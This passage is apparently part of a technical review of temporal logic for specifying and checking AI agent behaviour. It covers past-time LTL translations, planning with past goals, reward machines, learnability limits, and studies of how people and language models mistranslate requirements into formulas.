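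*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, October 2026) translates LTL with past operators to parity automata. The translation goes through limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make only finitely many nondeterministic choices on a run and suit systems with random behaviour. Both automata have at most doubly exponentially many states, the same bound as for LTL without past operators. Earlier translations to these two types of automata had to build a nondeterministic automaton first, whereas this one creates states only when a tool needs them.

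The method extends progression, the step-by-step rewriting that some monitors use. Past operators complicate this because the rewriting discards steps they refer to. Suppose the requirement is X(¬close S approve) and the first action is *approve*. If the rest of the run had to satisfy ¬close S approve by itself, the approval would no longer count. The translation therefore replaces S with a weaker version that is also true if ¬close has held since the remaining run began.

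Lidell and Piterman have not yet implemented their translations, so it's unclear whether shorter formulas make up for the extra bookkeeping in practice.

### Reducing a past goal to ordinary planning

For finite tasks, there is no need to build the automaton at all. De Giacomo and colleagues translate a planning problem with a pure-past goal into one that a standard planner can solve:

1. For each Y or S in the goal, add a variable for whether that operator's condition was true at the previous step. O and H count as S, because they are abbreviations for formulas with it. All the variables start as false.
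2. Add rules that compute the present truth of every subformula from these variables and the current state.
3. Give every action the same extra effect, which saves the present values for the next step.
4. Make the new goal "the whole formula is true now".

The variables are history variables, but the translation creates and updates them automatically. Their number grows at most linearly with the length of the goal. The fresh-approval rule needs only two variables, because its Y and S operators share one.

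The saving is clearest in the experiment where a lift must serve n passengers in any order. The goal is O served₁ ∧ … ∧ O servedₙ. A deterministic automaton has to record which passengers the lift has served, so it needs 2²⁰ states, or over a million, for 20 passengers. The translation adds 20 variables, and the planner explores only the combinations it needs.

De Giacomo and colleagues implemented the method as Plan4Past and paired it with two existing planners. They first rewrote ordinary goals in past form, which added little running time across 252 deterministic problems and 70 with uncertain outcomes. They then tested longer goals, with up to 20 conditions in the lift example. On deterministic problems, two rival tools that build explicit automata reached the five-minute limit far earlier than Plan4Past as the goals grew. On problems with uncertain outcomes, Plan4Past scaled much better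 than one rival and about as well as the other, and none of the tools solved many instances of one difficult domain.

No benchmark of goals written with past operators existed, so the comparison used goals that have short formulas with either past or future operators. Such goals suit the comparison but are not typical of all the goals one might write.

*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) compared Plan4Past with more methods, running seven in all on 30 combinations of task and constraint. Plan4Past and three other methods completed all 30. One of those three, labelled BM06, appears to be a 2006 method by Jorge Baier and Sheila McIlraith that was left out of the 2022 experiments because its code was no longer online. Across all seven methods, 179 of the 210 attempts succeeded, 25 ran out of memory and 6 ran out of time. Plan4Past is therefore a strong method, but others also handle moderate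 constraints.

A journal version of the planning method appeared in 2025. That same year, Benjamin Aminof and others extended LTLf and pure-past formulas to infinite traces, calling the extensions LTLf+ and PPLTL+.

### Plans that keep the goal within reach

Branching time enters planning when actions can fail. Suppose the command to isolate a machine sometimes has no effect, and let *isolated* mean that the machine is off the network. One plan repeats the command until it works. Another tries once and gives up if the command fails. Planning researchers distinguish three levels of guarantee, each of which corresponds to a CTL formula about the tree of the plan's possible runs:

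| Type of plan | Formula | Repeat until it works | Try once |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | EF isolated | yes | yes |
| strong cyclic | AG EF isolated | yes | no |
| strong | AF isolated | no | no |

No plan can be strong here, because the command might fail every time. A weak plan guarantees too little, since it may leave the machine connected after one failure. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes strong cyclic planning as a compromise between the two, in which every partial execution can be extended to one that reaches the goal. This is the same pattern as AG EF halt, "the agent can always still halt".

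LTL can't express the pattern by itself, but a fairness assumption gives an equivalent definition. De Giacomo and colleagues call a plan strong cyclic if every fair run reaches the goal. In a fair run, if an action recurs forever, so does each of its possible outcomes. If the plan has finitely many situations and every outcome has a fixed positive probability, AG EF isolated means that the agent isolates the machine with probability 1. This is because the agent has some chance of success within a bounded number of steps from any situation, so the probability that it still hasn't succeeded tends to zero as the run continues.

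A specification can also combine past operators with branching time. Plan4Past handles strong cyclic plans, so the goal inside AG EF can be a pure-past formula such as "the machine is isolated, and every isolation had a fresh approval". The past formula describes which histories count as success, and AG EF requires that success stays possible.

Extending the CTL encoding to other goals is harder. *The Planning Spectrum* attributes this to the way CTL and CTL* interleave path quantifiers with temporal operators.

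### Turning a formula into a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and the action. Temporal rules violate this assumption because they can also depend on what happened earlier. If a fresh approval is required, the same isolation in the same situation should earn a reward on a run where that approval was given and a penalty on a run where it wasn't.

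Designers can solve this problem by adding the automaton's state to what the agent observes. For the fresh-approval rule, a designer might give a reward of 1 for isolating a machine when the automaton is in *ready* and −10 for doing so when it is in *none*. The reward then depends only on the current environment state and automaton state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Researchers call an automaton that assigns rewards this way a *reward machine*. *DeepDFA* (2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which the agent sees the item it is standing on but not the items it has already visited. The automaton's state supplies the missing information.

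The use of past formulas for such rewards predates reward machines. De Giacomo and colleagues trace it to work by Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove in 1996.

### What finite training data cannot guarantee

Even with a suitable automaton, an agent may need an unlimited amount of experience. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy in an unknown environment. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned behaviour must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of training steps must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

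They answer that a formula meets this standard exactly when a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The agent checks at the first two steps" meets it, but F close and G ¬isolate do not.

Two environments show why. In each, the agent is dealing with an attack and has two commands, A and B:

| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| **First environment** | contains the attack with probability p | loses the machine for good with probability p |
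| **Second environment** | loses the machine for good with probability p | contains the attack with probability p |

Otherwise nothing changes and the agent tries again. The objective is F contained. Repeating the right command succeeds with probability 1 however small p is, and repeating the wrong one always fails. But until the agent has seen one of the rare events, it can't tell the environments apart and can only guess. The chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) attempts. For δ = 0.1 this gives:

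| p | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

Because p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no amount of training is enough for every environment.

The proof extends this to every formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. For each such formula, a run can repeat some sequence of steps any number of times without settling the verdict. Repeating the sequence forever gives one verdict, while leaving it in a suitable way after any number of repetitions gives the other. Yang and colleagues build environments where the agent stays in such a loop until a rare event takes it out. When they tested several existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as p fell.

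The theorem shows only that some environments defeat any learning algorithm. It is also less worrying for rules about the agent's own actions. An agent doesn't need to learn by trial and error that isolating a machine without approval breaks the fresh-approval rule, because the automaton already encodes this, and a gate can block the action. The difficulty arises when satisfying a formula depends on unknown effects in the environment.

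### Ways around the limit

One reply is to bound the horizon. If every training run ends after 100 steps, the objective becomes "contain the attack within 100 steps", and you can always tell by the end of a run whether the agent met it. An event with a one-in-a-million probability at each step then hardly matters, because it has at most a 0.01% chance of happening within the limit. Bounding only the time for each response isn't enough. "Every ticket is closed within 20 steps" is a safety property, but on an infinite run there may always be another ticket.

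Discounting gives later events less weight. If closing the ticket at step t is worth 0.99^t, events after the first thousand steps have almost no effect on the value, so finite data can suffice. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable without further assumptions, and that formulas with a single discount rate translate into finite reward machines.

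But discounting changes the objective. For example, one plan might close the ticket at step 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never close it, while another always closes it at step 50. Under the LTL objective, the second plan is better because it succeeds with probability 1. With the discount, the first is worth about 0.81 and the second about 0.61, so a trained agent would choose the first plan, which leaves one ticket in ten open forever.

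Other methods use an automaton with adjustable parameters, such as a discount rate that approaches 1. The learned behaviour becomes optimal for the LTL formula only in the limit, which no actual parameter setting reaches. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore treats these objectives as proxies for the real one. It also reports that counterexamples in 2019 showed the first such translation, from 2014, was not entirely correct. Later methods used limit-deterministic automata, which is one reason a translation from LTL with past to such automata could be useful for training.

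Knowing more about the environment also restores the guarantee. With a lower bound on p, for instance, the designer can calculate how many attempts are enough. But *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that such quantities are typically unknown, and aims instead for asymptotic optimality, where behaviour converges to the best possible as training continues. This is compatible with the negative result because it doesn't establish when training can stop.

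### Rewards for partial progress

If an agent is rewarded only once it has satisfied the whole formula, it has little to learn from early on. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, F takes the largest value so far, and G takes the smallest so far. In a pole-balancing task, for example, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls towards 0 as it tilts. A monitor stores these running values in registers and gives a reward at every step. If the agent violates a safety formula, the reward stays at zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

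They compared these quantitative monitors with true-or-false monitors and with rewards designed by hand, on 12 small control problems and games. The table shows the average degree of task completion during training, in percent, for half of them:

| Task | Hand-designed reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
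| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false one on 11 of the 12 tasks, with Frozen Lake as the exception. The hand-designed reward still did better than the quantitative monitor on nine tasks. Part of that gap may exist because Adalat and Belardinelli let their formulas use only what the agent could observe, while some of the hand-designed rewards used more information. The advantage over true-or-false monitors also depends on a good measure of progress. In a grid with obstacles, straight-line distance to the goal can lead the agent into a dead end.

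*Do It for HER* (2026) makes the propositions more expressive by allowing first-order formulas about numbers, lists or database relations, which an SMT solver evaluates. The title refers to hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed runs as successes at whatever they did achieve. A goal such as "bring the total to 50" suits this well, because a run that ends at 40 can serve as a successful example for the goal of 40.

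## How often do people and language models write the wrong formula?

Planners, monitors and training algorithms work from the formula as written, so an agent can satisfy the formula and still do the wrong thing if it doesn't express what its author meant. In one study of LTL, students got nearly half of their formulas wrong, and researchers got more than a quarter wrong. Language models usually write formulas with valid syntax, but their formulas have the right meaning less often.

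### What people get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Ninety students first wrote questions for each other, so that the ones that caused trouble could be identified. Three more groups then answered a selection of the questions: 57 students, 29 researchers (mostly in formal methods), and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions concerned simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Some asked for the meaning of a formula in English, and others for a formula that expressed an English sentence.

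Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended this work to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They tested two classes of students who had already studied LTL, a group recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics, and beginners on an embedded systems course. The beginners answered questions about ordinary LTL. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

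| Group | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |
| Students of LTLf, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| Students of LTLf, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium on LTLf, 2023 | 20 | 34 |
| Beginners, before their lecture on LTL | 48 | 66 |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 39 | 63 |

The questions differed between groups, and the symposium group was short of time, so the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking of the groups. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

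In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G ("always"). G was missing or, less often, superfluous in 64 of about 175 wrong answers. The most common mistake in reading formulas was treating U ("until") as if it were W, forgetting that U also requires its second condition to hold eventually. Half of the 57 students, 9 of the 11 who spoke aloud, and two of the researchers made this mistake.

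Other people put a condition at the wrong step, for example by writing "x ∧ y" for "x and then y". *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that also tests whether learners confuse "next" with "eventually". By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of its multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. Mistakes about "always" were again the most frequent, at 29% of the wrong answers.

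### Wrong formulas that accept bad runs

Suppose the incident-response agent must never isolate a machine after closing the ticket. The correct formula has two G operators, and leaving out either one makes it almost useless:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| G(close → G ¬isolate) | no isolation after any closing |
| close → G ¬isolate | no isolation if the very first action is *close* |
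| G(close → ¬isolate) | no closing and isolation in the same step |

The agent always starts by opening a ticket and takes one action per step, so it can't violate either of the last two formulas. Both accept the run

open, confirm, close, isolate, halt, …

A model checker would report that the agent satisfies the rule, and nothing in that report would suggest that the formula is at fault.

Confusing "next" with "later" has a similar effect. If the agent must close the ticket straight after each isolation, the formula is G(isolate → X close). With F in place of X, the formula also accepts

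open, confirm, approve, isolate, confirm, confirm, close, halt, …

where the agent returns to checking the alert before it closes the ticket.

Experts make subtler mistakes. When the researchers were asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", four of their answers had the same form as F(isolate ∧ X G ¬isolate), which means "at some point the agent isolates a machine, and never again after that". This formula allows any number of earlier isolations, because the last one is enough to satisfy F. For example, it accepts the sequence approve, isolate, isolate, close, halt, …. A correct version is ¬isolate U (isolate ∧ X G ¬isolate). Eight answers from the symposium group in the 2024 study contained the same mistake.

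Greenman and colleagues make such a mistake in their own paper on the subject. They describe G(red) U ¬red as unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because "until" then requires nothing of its left-hand side.

People also misjudge how long a finite trace must be. No finite trace with a red light can satisfy G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red light requires another one two steps later, but some participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues thought the formula required a trace of at least three steps. Six students wrote FG green to express "green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, but the formula has that meaning only in LTLf, because ordinary LTL has no final state.

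Replacing symbols with English words doesn't remove the problem. Alloy, the modelling language in the 2021 student survey, used the word "after" for X. Some students wrote "red after not red", as English grammar suggests, and the tool read the space before "after" as "and" without warning. Alloy's designers agreed to change how it treats such spaces. Policy languages that use words such as "formerly" and "since" could be misread in similar ways.

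### What language models get wrong

A parser can reject a formula that breaks the grammar of LTL, but it can't check whether a syntactically valid formula means what its author intended. *LTLGuard* (2026), which adds symbolic checks to small language models, measured the percentage of formulas that were syntactically valid and the percentage that were logically equivalent to the expected formula. The table gives both percentages for the full version of LTLGuard with Mistral 7B and for the most accurate version with each of the other two models.

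| Model | Valid, alone | Correct, alone | Valid, with LTLGuard | Correct, with LTLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 7.1 | 92.8 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3 mini 4B | 47.1 | 24.2 | 92.8 | 64.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51.4 | 31.4 | 92.8 | 67.1 |

With help, all three models produced valid formulas equally often, but their accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 67.1%, a difference that would not appear in a syntax score alone. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, wrote valid formulas nearly every time even without LTLGuard, which raised its accuracy from 68.5% to 78.6%.

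Frontier models do better than the smallest of these, but they aren't reliable either. In SENTINEL's tests on household robots, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got about a quarter of the formulas wrong.

Some of the models' mistakes resemble people's. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement that a system must set an output after entering a mode. GPT-4o left out the "eventually", so its formula required the output immediately. The same omission in the ticket rule would give G(open → close), which the agent violates as soon as it opens a ticket.

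Reported accuracy also depends on how a study scores translations. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 83% accuracy for a fine-tuned model that translated 36 rules written by users of a planning tool. This figure measures how similar the text of each formula was to a human-written one. By that measure, G(close → ¬isolate) and G(close → G ¬isolate) are about 94% similar even though they mean different things, because they differ by one symbol out of 18. However, many of the differences between the model's formulas and the human-written ones were only in the names of propositions, which are easy to repair. The model made no mistakes with temporal operators, but it left out an "and" or an "or" in four rules. For instance, "give the cook a snack while cooking" became "give the cook a snack at some point".

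Better evaluations accept any formula that is logically equivalent to the reference. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does this for 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses human judges to assess 450 formulas. Each model translates each requirement five times because its answer may vary. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) used new test data and found significant weaknesses in translation systems that had looked dependable on earlier datasets.

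Even a test of equivalence assumes that the sentence has one correct reading. Greenman and colleagues meant "blue will turn on" to include the case where the blue light is already on, but some students reasonably required it to be off first. A better translator can't resolve such an ambiguity without asking whoever wrote the sentence.

### Translation into a planning language

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues reports a wider gap between syntax and meaning for PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planners use to describe a starting situation, the available actions and a goal. PDDL isn't a temporal logic. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid PDDL 96.1% of the time without examples, but only 24.8% of its output was semantically correct. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

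Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as Very Low, the bottom of a four-level scale adapted from medical research. This means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The result comes from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. It is also weak, indirect evidence about LTL, because a PDDL problem has to describe a whole situation rather than one rule. The review's finding that leading models write valid LTL more than 90% of the time is rated Moderate and rests on at least four studies. The review gives no comparable overall figure for how often that LTL is correct.

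### Does the choice of logic affect the error rate?

None of these studies asked people or models to express the same requirements in both past and future form, or in both LTL and CTL. Greenman and colleagues say that their work doesn't address the debate over linear and branching time, and that a study of CTL might have revealed different mistakes. The CaMeLoT project measured how often language models write valid CTL, but not whether that CTL has the right meaning.

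Claims that one style is more intuitive rest mostly on experience. Greenman and colleagues point out that the designers of the hardware languages Sugar and ForSpec claimed, without rigorous evidence, that their languages were easy to use. Vardi told Greenman's team that many of ForSpec's design choices came from extensive but informal discussions with users.

Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, tested translation into past-time LTL. They took 30 sentences from an existing LTL benchmark and changed them to refer to the past:

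| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with definitions of the operators | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 570 examples | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, with definitions and three examples | 43% |
| Gemini, with definitions and three examples | 47% |
| GPT-4, with definitions and three examples | 93% |

GPT-3.5 mixed up past and future operators, and it sometimes translated "whenever" without an "always in the past", the same omission that people make with G. Cohen and Peled attribute some of the difficulty to the scarcity of past-time LTL in training data. But their experiment can't show whether the past form is harder, because changing the sentences also changed their meaning, and they didn't test the same models on the originals. All of these models are old, and GPT-4's score suggests that the choice of model mattered more than whether the operators referred to the past or the future.

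Past operators might prevent some human mistakes. "The agent isolates exactly one machine" can be written as

F isolate ∧ G(isolate → ¬Y O isolate)

where the second part says that no isolation has another one before it. Here the author states the condition on earlier steps directly, which is the part that the researchers forgot. But the formula uses two operators that few people know, and they may make new mistakes with those. An experiment could settle this by giving one group future operators and another group past operators for the same list of requirements.

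### Choosing from a catalogue of patterns

One remedy is to start from a ready-made formula instead of writing one from scratch. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected 555 specifications from research and industry in the late 1990s and found that 511 (92%) fitted a small set of patterns. The most common was *response* ("whenever this happens, that follows"). Others include *absence* ("this never happens") and *precedence* ("this happens only after that"). Their catalogue gives a formula for each pattern in both LTL and CTL.

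The author also chooses a *scope*, the part of the run to which the pattern applies. This choice is easy to overlook. Suppose each isolation needs an approval for the current ticket. Two of the scopes give these formulas, slightly simplified for an agent that takes one action per step:

| Scope | Formula |
|---|---|
| between *open* and *close* | G((open ∧ F close) → (¬isolate U (approve ∨ close))) |
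| after *open*, until *close* | G(open → (¬isolate W (approve ∨ close))) |

The first scope applies only to tickets that the agent eventually closes. An agent that isolates a machine without approval and never closes the ticket would satisfy the first scope but violate the second. The second scope is safer for this rule.

CaMeLoT's typed templates also guarantee valid syntax. But the language model can still choose the wrong pattern, and the template itself can be wrong, as with Fang's use of Y for "prior approval".

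### Generating both directions from one sentence

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements written in restricted English. Each sentence has fields for the scope, triggering condition, responsible component, timing and required response. For the approval rule, the component is "agent", the timing is "until approve" and the response is "not isolate".

FRET generates one future-time formula and one past-time formula from these fields. For this rule, the future-time formula amounts to ¬isolate W approve, and the past-time formula amounts to H(isolate → O approve), evaluated at the latest step. An engineer can give the future version to a model checker and the past version to a runtime monitor without translating between them by hand. FRET's developers used a model checker to verify that the two versions agree.

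FRET also gives fixed meanings to words that are ambiguous in ordinary English. "When" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" refers to every step at which it is true. If the condition is "a ticket is open", "when" triggers the requirement once per ticket, and "whenever" triggers it at every step until the ticket closes. Whoever writes the requirement still has to know this convention, because choosing the wrong word produces two formulas that agree with each other but are both wrong.

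### Checking a formula against example runs

People are much better at judging whether a run satisfies a formula than at writing one. In the LTLf groups studied by Greenman and colleagues, only 2% to 8% of the answers to such questions were wrong, compared with 21% to 34% for writing. An author can use this by listing some runs, deciding which of them the rule should allow, and comparing those decisions with the formula's verdicts. For "never isolate after closing the ticket":

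| Run | Should be allowed? | G(close → G ¬isolate) | G(close → ¬isolate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, confirm, close, halt | yes | true | true |
| open, confirm, approve, isolate, close, halt | yes | true | true |
| open, confirm, close, isolate, halt | no | false | true |

Only the last run reveals the missing G. Logs from a well-behaved agent would contain no such run, so whoever writes the formula has to invent one. Runs that the rule should allow help find the opposite mistake, a formula that forbids too much. For example, the first run shows the error in an approval rule written with U instead of W.

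A program can also find informative runs. The tutor described by Prasad and colleagues creates plausible wrong answers by applying known mistakes, such as deleting a G, to a correct formula. When a learner picks a wrong answer, the tutor shows a run on which the two formulas differ. A specification tool could apply the same mistakes to a formula that someone has just written, show runs on which the versions differ, and let the writer decide whether the rule should allow each run.

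*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison for agents that follow written procedures. One language model translates the manual into LTL, and another invents test runs and labels each as compliant or not. A conventional program then evaluates the formula on each run and reports every result that differs from the label. The translating model can revise the formula or dispute the label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. If both models misread the manual in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error.

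Some evidence suggests that a model can produce correct example runs for a sentence even when it gets the formula wrong. Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 for runs that satisfied or violated each of their 30 sentences. It was right for 78 of the 90 runs meant to satisfy a sentence and 85 of the 90 meant to violate one. For the two sentences it had mistranslated, five out of six runs were right, so checking the formulas against those runs could have exposed the mistakes.

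*U-Define* instead translates each formula back into English for the user to approve. This can reveal a wrong proposition or a lost "and", but the English may be as ambiguous as the original sentence. For example, "no isolation until an approval" is a natural translation of both ¬isolate U approve and ¬isolate W approve. If the agent dismisses a false alarm, so that no isolation or approval ever occurs, the run satisfies the second formula but violates the first, which requires an eventual approval.
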